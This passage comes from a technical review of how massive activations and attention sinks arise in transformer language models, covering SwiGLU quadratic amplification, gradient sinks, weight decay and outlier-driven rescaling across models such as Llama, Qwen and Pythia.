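Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the output of each block separately and found that one or two early feed-forward blocks write the massive activations. This happens in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B and layer 7 of Qwen3 8B. The residual stream then carries the large values forward, and the middle blocks change the same coordinates by only a hundredth to a thousandth as much.

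Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign, which returns the token to an ordinary scale. This happens in the feed-forward block of layer 31 in Llama 2 7B and in the last attention block in Qwen3 14B.

This is a clear case of cancellation. Heimersheim and Turner thought cancellation would be difficult because a block receives the stream's direction but not its length. Here the length hardly varies between texts, so a late block can learn roughly how much to subtract.

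Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also trace massive activations to one layer, which they call the massive emergence layer. They place it at layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 7 in Qwen3 8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same layers for the two Qwen models, but also found that layer 5 contributes in Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3, however, they locate the jump in layer 2 of the 8B model, whereas Shi and colleagues locate it in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version.

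### The quadratic amplifier

The feed-forward blocks in these models use a design called SwiGLU, which has three weight matrices instead of two. Each hidden neuron i takes two dot products with the normalized input x, one with its gate weights g_i and one with its "up" weights u_i. It passes the first through a function called SiLU and multiplies the results. Output coordinate k is then a weighted sum over neurons:

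y_k = Σ_i D_ki · SiLU(g_i·x) · (u_i·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. For example, SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes the gate values very little on tokens that develop massive activations. They therefore replace SiLU(z) with z:

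1. The output becomes y_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i·x)(u_i·x). This is a quadratic form, xᵀU_k x, where U_k = Σ_i D_ki g_i u_iᵀ.
2. Since xᵀU_k x and xᵀU_kᵀx are the same number, U_k can give way to its symmetric part, S_k = (U_k + U_kᵀ)/2.
3. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors s_j of length 1, with eigenvalues λ_j. In terms of these, y_k ≈ Σ_j λ_j (s_j·x)².
4. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue λ is far larger than the others, which leaves y_k ≈ λ (s·x)².

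If the normalization gains are one, x has squared length d, where d is the number of coordinates. With θ for the angle between x and s, the dot product s·x equals √d cos θ, so

y_k ≈ λ d cos²θ

The last line of the paper's derivation is printed as λ√d cos θ, but it should be λ(√d cos θ)². With 4,096 coordinates and a cosine of 0.8, the correct formula gives 2,621λ and the printed one gives 51λ. When the gains are not all equal to 1, the squared length of x replaces d.

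For a random direction, cos²θ averages 1/d, so the output for a typical token would be around λ. The output for a token that points mostly along s would be thousands of times as large.

The coordinates with massive activations also share nearly the same s, so they become large together, in a ratio set by their eigenvalues. For certain hidden neurons, D has unusually large entries in these coordinates, and the vectors g_i and u_i are nearly parallel, which may explain the shared direction. If g_i = c·u_i, neuron i adds c·D_ki(u_i·x)² to every coordinate k. Its trigger direction is then u_i for every coordinate, and its output is its column of D scaled by c(u_i·x)².

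This derivation explains why massive activations are large, but not why they lie along coordinate axes. Rotating the stream and the weights together would preserve every dot product, yet the neuron would write an equally long vector spread over many coordinates. Something else in training must concentrate the neuron's column of D on two or three entries.

### One coordinate or one direction

The assumption about SiLU holds less well in other models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the gate values before and after SiLU on first tokens in six models. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. They were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Mao and colleagues consider the assumption approximately valid only for Llama 2 7B.

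However, the comparison covers all hidden neurons, while the approximation has to hold only for those that produce the large values. Mao and colleagues' derivation also gives quadratic growth. If one input coordinate keeps growing while the others stay fixed, neurons with a positive gate weight for that coordinate pass their values through almost unchanged, and neurons with a negative weight shut off. The block's output then approaches the square of the coordinate times a fixed vector.

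They identify one such coordinate in each of the six models, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894 of the normalized input to layer 2's feed-forward block. In their example, this coordinate is 8.8 on the first token, and all the token's other coordinates are below 2 in absolute value. On the four later tokens, coordinate 894 lies between −0.8 and 1.1.

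To test its effect, they fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. The block's weights are consistent with this result. When coordinate 894 is large, one hidden neuron dominates the output almost completely, and its column of output weights is concentrated on a few coordinates. So in this model, both the trigger and the result lie close to coordinate axes.

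A further test suggests that the trigger involves more than this coordinate. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. The share stayed at its normal 0.89 when they set the coordinate to zero, which removes its contribution to every dot product, and even when they lowered it to −2.5. It dropped to 0.46, and the massive activations disappeared, only when the coordinate was about −7.5 or lower. The first token's other coordinates probably push the same neuron in the same direction, so only a strongly negative value closes the gate.

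The remaining 0.46 is less than it seems, because the first token can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, uniform attention would still give the first token an average of 0.29.

### First tokens and delimiters

Almost any token can produce massive activations if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in each model's vocabulary in the first position. Massive activations appeared for 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B, and for at least 98.4% of tokens in each of the seven models tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. At later positions, the same tokens rarely produced massive activations.

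The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, in every head. The attention block's output is therefore a fixed matrix times the token's normalized vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that this matrix steers the first token towards the trigger direction s. At later positions, the output also includes the values of earlier tokens.

A fixed matrix still gives different results for different tokens, so this does not fully explain why nearly the whole vocabulary ends up near s. The token vectors may share a component that the matrix maps onto s. The exceptions fit this idea. Their vectors have stayed close to their random starting values, so they would have little of any component learned in training.

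GPT-2 has an additional signal, the learned position embedding it adds to each token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that deleting the first position embedding largely destroys the sink, while deleting the start-of-text token's own vector barely changes it. The first feed-forward block turns this position embedding into the massive activations. Swapping the block's outputs for the first position and another position strongly affected the sink, but swapping the original embeddings did not.

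Full stops and newlines reach the trigger direction in much the same way as a first token. Their vectors point in nearly the same direction as the vector of normalization gains, which makes them unusually long after RMSNorm. With two coordinates and gains of 2 and 0.5, for example, RMSNorm turns (1, 0) into a vector of length 2.8 and (0, 1) into one of length 0.7. A longer input lengthens both the query and the key, so a positive score between a token and itself grows with the square of the length. In several early heads, the delimiter therefore attends mainly to itself whatever precedes it, and the fixed matrix again determines most of the output.

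Gains also matter on the first token. Shi and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Qwen3 4B, RMSNorm begins to amplify the first token much more than other tokens, just before the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. The extra length is concentrated in coordinates with large gains. Removing this normalization made the massive activations much smaller but did not prevent them. Without the feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers but faded later. Because each gain scales a single coordinate, this is another way coordinate axes affect the process in a trained model.

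### From a large value to a fixed key

After normalization, a token with massive activations has a few large entries and almost nothing elsewhere. With gains of one, no entry can exceed √d, or 64 in Llama 2 7B, where the two typical values become 55 and −32. The token's key in any head is then approximately

k ≈ 55·w_1415 − 32·w_2533

where w_j is the column of the head's key matrix that multiplies coordinate j. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations vary before the early feed-forward block and have cosine similarities close to 1 after it, so they all get nearly the same key.

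A fixed key produces an attention sink in some heads but not in others. In a head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed key than to other tokens' keys, so the fixed key regularly gets the highest score. In a head without a sink, the fixed key and the ordinary keys are about equally far from the queries. The massive activation gives every later head the same reference point, and each head's weights determine whether a sink forms there.

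Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute attention sinks partly to the sparsity of the normalized vector, but the same pathway would work just as well in a rotated basis, where the vector is not sparse.

### Training with smaller activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one setting at a time. They report using 100 billion tokens per run, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

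| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Input and output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Output, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing each block's output limits how much one block can write to the stream. This cut the largest activation by a factor of 7, or 41 when input normalization applied only to queries and keys. The sink ratio barely changed in either case, and perplexity improved slightly.

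These two results are weaker than they look, because RMSNorm's output depends on the relative sizes of a vector's entries. If the ordinary entries of a 4,096-coordinate vector were about 1, a single value of 520 would still account for over 98% of the squared length, and a value of 92 would account for two-thirds. The token could still become nearly constant after normalization.

DynamicTanh provides better evidence. It replaces normalization with a tanh function applied to each coordinate separately, so a large value levels off without shrinking the others. This removes the pathway from a large value to a fixed key, yet the model had the highest sink ratio of the four. It still used the first token as its sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not identify how. However, results with DynamicTanh conflict across studies. Because it acts on individual coordinates, it also gives the residual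 stream a privileged basis by design.

The researchers also changed the feed-forward block.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Two matrices with a GeLU function | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One matrix, no nonlinear function | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None (extra attention blocks instead) | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

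GeLU has nearly the same shape as SiLU, but a GeLU block does not multiply two dot products, so its output grows only linearly with a large input. The GeLU block still produced massive activations almost as large as SwiGLU's, also in a single step. The linear and attention-only models built up smaller ones over several layers. SwiGLU models therefore produce massive activations through quadratic amplification, but other models can produce them without it.

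Head width affected sinks more than any other attention setting. With 32 heads, widening each from 8 to 128 entries raised the sink ratio from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest activation from 291 to 3,818. Wider heads also make the attention blocks bigger, and perplexity fell from 11.3 to 10.1. But the sink ratio still rose with head width when the researchers held the total width constant, from 11.0% with 512 heads of width 8 to 52.1% with 16 heads of width 256. They attribute this to wide heads having room to keep the sink's key well apart from the other keys.

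Sinks and massive activations rose together in most of these runs, but often not when the training settings changed.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as many tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate a quarter as high | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate kept constant | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |

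Doubling the training data halved the largest activation and made sinks more common, while removing weight decay increased the largest activation and made sinks less common. Beyond a certain size, a larger activation has little further effect, because normalization has already made the token's vector nearly constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink ratio indicates how well training has gone, but a constant learning rate produced more sinks and a worse model.

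Massive activations and attention sinks diverged much more when the researchers computed the training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120. The largest activation reached 42,365 and the sink ratio fell to 8.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was never trained to predict at such early positions. Sinks could be more common at later positions.

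### Removing them from a trained model

Interventions on trained models, by contrast, can give the impression that attention sinks need massive activations. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first feed-forward block's output on the start-of-text token in Llama 3 8B. That token's norm then stayed no more than twice that of other tokens. The share of heads with a sink on it, normally 85% to 100% in the affected layers, dropped to zero throughout the network. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations develop in several stages, so removing one block's output has only a partial effect.

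In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) instead fixed the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median for the layer, on every token and between all layers. The table shows the average attention to the first token and the prediction loss.

| Model | Attention, original | Attention, clamped | Loss, original | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
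| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama 3 8B, clamping coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 almost eliminated the sink. The attention that had gone to the sink spread over the text, and attention from each token to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any of the models.

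In GPT-2 and Pythia, clamping the top three coordinates left the sinks intact but damaged predictions, possibly because it also changed those coordinates on ordinary tokens. Li attributes the sinks' persistence to architecture, since both models use LayerNorm, while Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position entirely inside attention. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters, and Li used only eight texts. The sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia may also rely on large coordinates beyond the top three.

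Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from the massive emergence layer, not from the softmax. Li's timing measurements are compatible with this, as massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But in Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues also observed a sink in the emergence layer's attention block, which runs before the feed-forward block that writes the large values. They attribute this sink to the first token's direction, which was already consistent by then. If so, a sink can begin without the massive activation, which then strengthens or maintains it in later layers.

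### Why both results can hold

Removing massive activations from a trained model tests whether its heads use them. To test whether heads can learn an alternative, a model has to be trained with much smaller ones. In a standard pre-norm model, the key matrices after the early feed-forward block are trained with a first token that has a particular, nearly constant vector, so removing that vector gives them an input they have never received. A model trained with a different design can learn different key matrices and another way to mark the first token.

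Shi and colleagues show the difference within one model, Qwen3 4B. They set some or all of the first token's coordinates to zero at the input to attention, from the emergence layer onwards. Accuracies are averages over five benchmarks.

| Coordinates set to zero | Applied after fine-tuning | Applied during fine-tuning as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| The 10% with the largest gains | 64.9% | 64.9% |
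| All | 37.9% | 62.2% |

Setting all coordinates to zero lowered performance by 26.5 points when the model had no chance to adapt, but by only 2.2 points when it was fine-tuned with them set to zero. Kovaleva and colleagues saw the same pattern in BERT, which could largely do without its outlier dimensions if they were disabled before fine-tuning.

A zeroed token can still absorb attention, which may be why fine-tuning works so well here. Its key is zero, so its score is zero for every query, and its value adds nothing to the output. For later tokens, this is equivalent to the extra 1 in the denominator of softmax-1, so the fine-tuned model can learn to leave a head idle without a massive activation.

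Shi and colleagues interpret the improvement from masking 10% of the coordinates as evidence that sinks are useful but too rigid. The gain was only half a point and did not carry over consistently to other models. The same method, applied after fine-tuning, slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on all five benchmarks.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* reports that removing the sink token's value vector brought attention sinks back even with massive activations fully suppressed, which is another way to separate the two effects. This fits the paper's argument that both effects limit mixing between tokens. Heavy attention to the first token would normally copy that token's content to every other position. A massive activation prevents this by making the content nearly constant, and removing the value vector prevents it directly.

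Attention sinks may also influence massive activations during training. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, show that sinks can concentrate gradients, so training could link the two even if a sink does not need a massive activation to work.

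## Gradient pressure and weight decay: what sets the size of massive activations

Normalization makes the size of a massive activation almost irrelevant to the blocks that receive it. If the two huge values on the first token in Llama 2 7B were ten times smaller, the blocks would still receive nearly the same vector. The direction of a longer vector is harder for later blocks to change, but Chen and Yao propose another reason for the size, which involves the backward pass, the part of training that computes how the loss depends on each vector and weight.

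### Gradients collect at the sink

In an attention head, the output at position t is y_t = Σ_j a_tj v_j, where a_tj is the weight that token t gives to token j. Changing the value vector v_s therefore changes y_t by a_ts times as much. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to y_t, the chain rule gives

gradient on v_s = Σ(t ≥ s) a_ts g_t

Every later token that attends to token s sends part of its gradient back to v_s. Chen and Yao call a token where gradients accumulate in this way a gradient sink. Suppose 1,000 tokens each give the first token 80% of their attention, and each g_t has length 1. The gradient on the first token's value then has length 800 if all the g_t point the same way, and about 25 if their directions are random and independent.

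Chen and Yao turn this into a bound by writing each g_t as a shared average μ plus noise. With M for the sum of the attention weights on token s and S for the sum of their squares,

M²‖μ‖² ≤ average squared length of the gradient on v_s ≤ M²‖μ‖² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

where σ² limits the size of the noise and ρ limits its correlation between positions. If μ is zero, the lower limit is zero too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a sink has a large gradient.

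Measurements show that it usually does. Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models with about 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters. The gradient at the normalized input to attention was mostly 10 to 100 times as large on the first token as on other tokens. Most of the excess came through the values and some through the keys, which also collect gradients from later tokens. None came through the queries, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its query has no effect and the query's gradient is exactly zero.

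### Division by the RMS on the way back

RMSNorm divides the stream by its RMS on the way forward, and it does the same to the gradient on the way back:

‖gradient on h‖ ≤ (largest gain / RMS(h)) · ‖gradient on Norm(h)‖

Suppose the gains are one and a gradient of length 40 arrives at the normalized vector. The gradient passed back through the normalization into the stream has a length of at most 40 if the token's RMS is 1, but less than 0.9 if its RMS is 46, as for the first token in Llama 2 7B. The gradient along the skip connection is unaffected.

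In the trained models, this shrinkage was nearly inversely proportional to the vector's norm. As a result, the total gradient on the first token changed little across most attention blocks, even where attention had strongly amplified it. The main exceptions were in the first layer.

Chen and Yao interpret massive activations as an adaptive response to the gradient sink. The bound alone can't establish this, because gradient descent lowers the loss, and the loss has no term that rewards small gradients. The bound also gives only a minimum size, since any larger RMS would shrink the gradient further.

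### V-scale

To test the idea, Chen and Yao weakened the gradient sink by another route and checked whether the massive activations shrank. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C is a learned constant for each head that starts near the typical squared length of a value. A value vector with a squared length of 9C keeps 90% of its length, while one with a squared length of C/9 keeps 10%. For the short vector, the gradient also shrinks to 10% in most directions and to 28% along the vector itself. V-scale mainly affects sink tokens because their values are usually short, and it doesn't act on the queries or keys.

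In the 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale cut the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other tokens from 40.3 to 5.6. Attention sinks remained about as common, but the first token's norm was clearly lower. The norm fell most in the output of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't modify, so the model must have learned to write smaller values there.

But V-scale also changes the forward pass. It makes short value vectors even shorter, so a head can more easily add almost nothing to the residual stream, and the massive activations might have shrunk for that reason. Chen and Yao therefore trained a control model that applied the scaling only to gradients and left the forward pass unchanged. This model also kept its sinks and had much weaker massive activations, which is the best evidence that gradients are part of the cause.

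Quantization gives an indirect measure of how much the extreme values shrank. The table compares models with one billion parameters. In the retrieval test, a model must find one of several facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens.

| Arithmetic | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, V-scale | Retrieval, standard | Retrieval, V-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 22.84 | 22.83 | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| 8-bit, a scale for each token | 23.16 | 23.04 | 63.4% | 66.9% |
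| 8-bit, one fixed scale for all tokens | 33.55 | 25.46 | 2.8% | 56.0% |

A fixed scale has to cover the largest value on any token, so it does far more damage to the standard model. Nearly all the damage came from quantizing the last matrix of the feed-forward blocks, which writes the massive activations, and the inputs to that matrix. The 16-bit results suggest that a model of this size loses little or nothing when its massive activations are smaller.

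### Large values without attention

Gradient sinks can't explain every massive activation, because similar values occur in networks without attention. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found such values in a simple feed-forward network with residual connections, trained to recognize handwritten digits, and in the image model ResNet18.

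One hypothesis is that large values make a network robust to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. A ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for any negative input, switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. The distance from x to this boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If one coordinate of x is huge and every neuron gives it enough weight, x lies far from every boundary, so a small change to the input switches no neurons.

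In a small GPT model, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same under attack. Zeroing the four dominant activations reduced this to 2.0%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it to 57.3%. But zeroing the dominant ones also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so the loss of robustness may be part of the general damage. The argument also fits pre-norm transformers poorly, since normalization limits how far a large value can move the input to a neuron. It may explain large values better in other networks than in Llama 2 7B.

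### The emergence curve

Massive activations are absent at the start of training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed their growth through the published checkpoints of nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For each of 188 layers, they fitted the ratio of the largest activation to the median with a curve that has five parameters:

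ratio(t) = A · exp(−κx) · ln(x) + K, with x = τt + t_0

Here t is the training step, A sets the height, κ the rate of decay, τ and t_0 the timing, and K the level that the ratio eventually approaches. The fit explained 98.4% of the variance on average.

In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio typically peaks early and then declines. In the middle layers, where the ratio is highest, it keeps rising until training ends at step 143,000. One formula covers both shapes because its peak can come after the last step. Setting the derivative to zero gives κ · x · ln(x) = 1, so with κ = 0.1 the peak is at x = 5.73. If t_0 is 1 and τ is 0.0001, that is about step 47,000, but if τ is 0.00001 it is about step 473,000. A peak after the last step is an extrapolation from the formula, and nobody has observed one in these models.

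Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five parameters from the architecture. They predicted K well, explaining up to 85% of its variance in held-out layers, but could barely predict τ. They conclude that designers could control massive activations before training begins. This goes beyond the evidence, because all the layers came from one model family in which depth, width and the number of heads mostly grow together.

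The curve also describes a ratio, which can rise while the massive activation shrinks. McClendon and colleagues observed this in one layer of a 51-million-parameter model. The ratio rose throughout training, reaching about 400, but the largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then declined more slowly than the median.

### Growth against weight decay

McClendon and colleagues looked for what stops the growth. AdamW changes a set of weights w at each step by

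−η(u + λw)

where η is the learning rate, u is the gradient after Adam's scaling, and λ is the strength of weight decay. For a given coordinate, let w be all the weights that write to it. These weights grow when u pushes them outwards by more than a fraction λ of their size, and shrink when it pushes by less.

To test the role of weight decay, they resumed training the 51-million-parameter model from a checkpoint near the peak, with decay either on or off. They also trained with several strengths of decay. Some results concern the median activation, which measures global scale, and others concern the largest activation.

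| Weight decay | Learning rate | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Constant | Median | Keeps rising |
| On | Constant | Median | Falls 11% |
| On | Falling | Median | Falls 18% |
| On | Constant | Largest value | Levels off |
| 0.05 to 0.4 | Falling | Largest value | Peaks earlier and lower with stronger decay |

Removing decay near the peak is the cleanest of these tests because both runs used the same data in the same order. It shows that decay turns growth in the median into decline, but not that it does the same to the massive activation, which only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

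When the weight decay λ was varied, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), so four times as much decay halved the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the largest activation was also bigger without decay, by a factor of about three.

McClendon and colleagues explain the exponent as a balance between the outward push and weight decay. Suppose an activation of size m is proportional to the length of w, and the push is proportional to m^q. At the peak, the push divided by the length of w equals λ, so m^(q−1) is proportional to λ, and m is proportional to λ^(−1/(1−q)). An exponent of −1/2 requires q = −1, so the push must halve when the activation doubles.

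The model doesn't predict the exponent, because q comes from the same measurements. It does separately predict that m should increase with the square root of time if growth is proportional to 1/m and decay is still negligible, and the length of w did so before the peak. The model doesn't cover the decline that follows. At a decay of 0.1, w kept growing from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why.

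The gradient, as well as weight decay, limits the size of massive activations. When the weights that write the largest activation were doubled and training resumed, most of the excess disappeared within 300 steps. Even at the maximum learning rate of 0.0006, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks weights by less than 2% in that time. The gradient must therefore have caused most of the reduction, which suggests that an oversized activation raises the loss.

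### Total size and single coordinates

The gradient bound depends on the RMS of the whole vector, regardless of which coordinates supply it. McClendon and colleagues checked this by removing large coordinates one at a time and multiplying the gradient on the sink token by its RMS. If the gradient is proportional to 1/RMS, this product should stay constant. The product was 0.94 without the largest coordinate and between 0.89 and 0.95 without each of the others.

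The largest coordinate therefore has no special effect on the gradient. However, this is a weak test of the 1/RMS law, because removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5%, less than the spread of the products. Chen and Yao's measurements cover a much wider range of norms and support the law better.

A second experiment raised the sink token's RMS by the same amount in two ways. One doubled the weights for the largest coordinate, and the other scaled up the top 16 coordinates together, which changed the vector's direction far less. Further training removed 73% of the excess in one case and 71% in the other, so training seems to regulate the token's total size.

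These perturbation tests used only the 51-million-parameter model, where the largest activation is at the top of a continuous range of sizes. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, a few coordinates are far larger than all the rest, so there are no others of comparable size to use as controls.

When the gains are equal, a massive activation shrinks the gradient by the same amount whether it is concentrated in two or three coordinates or spread over all of them by a rotation. Gradient pressure can therefore help explain why the sink token's vector is long, but not why its length is concentrated in a few coordinates.

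### Which coordinates become large

Which coordinates are largest on the sink token depends on the random seed. In three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed, the top three coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The runs had none of these in common, but picking three of the model's 1,024 coordinates at random for each run would also give no overlap about 97% of the time. Two runs of the 51-million-parameter model did share coordinate 399 among their top three, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the choice may not be completely random.

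Which coordinates become the largest is settled early in training. In the default run of Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that were largest at the end were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. As other large coordinates shrank, these three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared norm rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

Adam's scaling helps keep the large coordinates large, because it turns a tiny gradient that always points the same way into a full-sized step, while gradients that keep changing sign mostly cancel. McClendon and colleagues used gradients on Wikipedia text to estimate the outward push on these coordinates' weights. Without the scaling, the push was about 0.0001, far below Pythia's weight decay of 0.01. With it, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates as a group and stayed near zero for random ones. This fits the finding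 that small models trained with SGD have few outliers. The push doesn't explain which large coordinates survive, because those that later collapsed received a similar one.

McClendon and colleagues describe a massive activation as a role that different coordinates can fill. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* supports this with a transformer whose residual stream has two parts, one for intermediate work and a protected one that the model uses to make its prediction. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the massive activation formed again in fixed coordinates of the protected part.

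The architecture thus does not single out coordinate 357 of Pythia-410m, which is special only in one trained network. But the coordinate axes as a set are privileged, because a random direction would spread its length over most of the 1,024 coordinates, whereas in the default run nearly all of the length ended up in three.

McClendon and colleagues also infer that suppressing single coordinates may not work, because the sink would re-form on others. The seed comparison doesn't show this, because it compares separate training runs. When they zeroed the weights for the largest coordinate and resumed training, the activation re-formed in the same coordinate.

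## Outliers as rescaling factors in Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models

Chen and Yao explain the size of massive activations by their effect on gradients. Qiu, Huang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, propose that both massive activations and outlier dimensions serve a purpose in the forward pass. In what they call outlier-driven rescaling, a large value raises the denominator of a normalization, which shrinks the other values being normalized.

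### Four models with different outliers

Qiu, Huang and colleagues ran the same texts through four open models and averaged the attention weights and stream values over all layers.

| Model | Change to softmax attention | Sink on the first token | Massive activations | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gate on each head's output | Weaker | No | Yes |
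| GPT-OSS | Learned sink score | No | No | Yes |

All four models have an outlier dimension, including the two without massive activations. In Qwen3-Next the largest value in the stream is only 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens. The design of attention therefore seems to affect massive activations much more than outlier dimensions. The four models differ in many other ways, but a more controlled test supports this. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with linear attention, which has no softmax, the massive activations disappeared but the outlier dimensions remained.

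GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models from 2025, gives each head a learned number b that competes with the tokens for attention:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …)

According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model discards the share that goes to b and does not rescale the other weights. If b is 3 and three tokens each have a score of 0, each token gets a weight of 0.04 instead of the 0.33 it would get without b. With b fixed at 0, the formula is softmax-1.

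Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues disagree about GPT-OSS, because they found both attention sinks and massive activations on its first token. They suggest that the model still needs massive activations because its learned sink has no value vector and so can't add a constant to the output. However, in Gu and colleagues' small models, a learned key removed both effects even with its value fixed at zero. The more important difference may be that GPT-OSS's sink score b is the same for every query, whereas a learned key gives each query its own score. That makes GPT-OSS closer to softmax-1, which didn't remove massive activations from a small GPT-2.

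Averaging over layers could explain part of the disagreement. Some GPT-OSS layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that attention to the first token is zero by design once that token has left the window, so an average over all layers understates the sinks in the full-attention layers. Averaging should not hide massive activations, though, because they usually persist through many layers, so the disagreement about them remains unresolved.

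### How one coordinate rescales the rest

A block that comes before an RMSNorm can scale all the ordinary coordinates in the norm's output up or down by changing one outlier. Suppose a vector has 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100. Its RMS is √((999 + 10,000) / 1,000), or 3.3, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.30. The outlier becomes 30, but a gain of 0.006 on that coordinate reduces it to 0.18. If the outlier were 50 instead of 100, the ordinary coordinates would shrink only to 0.53.

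The small gain is essential. With equal gains, RMSNorm always produces a vector of the same length, and a larger outlier just takes up more of it. Qiu, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the RMS of the normalized vector:

RMS ≤ g_max · √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

Here g_max is the largest gain, r is the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, and the outlier's gain is at most ε times g_max. The limit doesn't depend on r when ε is 1, but it falls as r grows when ε is close to zero. In the example, r is 0.95, which gives 0.30.

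Trained models have small gains on outlier dimensions. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was the outlier dimension, and its gain fell as low as 0.004 while most other gains stayed near 1. The large value in that coordinate therefore raises the RMS but contributes little to the block's input.

An outlier that never varies could still be useful, because it lets a block receive some information about the length of the rest of the vector, which normalization would otherwise remove. If the 999 ordinary coordinates double from 1 to 2 while the outlier stays at 100, their normalized values rise from 0.30 to 0.53. Without the outlier, they would be 1 in both cases. This follows from the formula, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues did not test whether models use this information, and they leave open why rescaling helps training.

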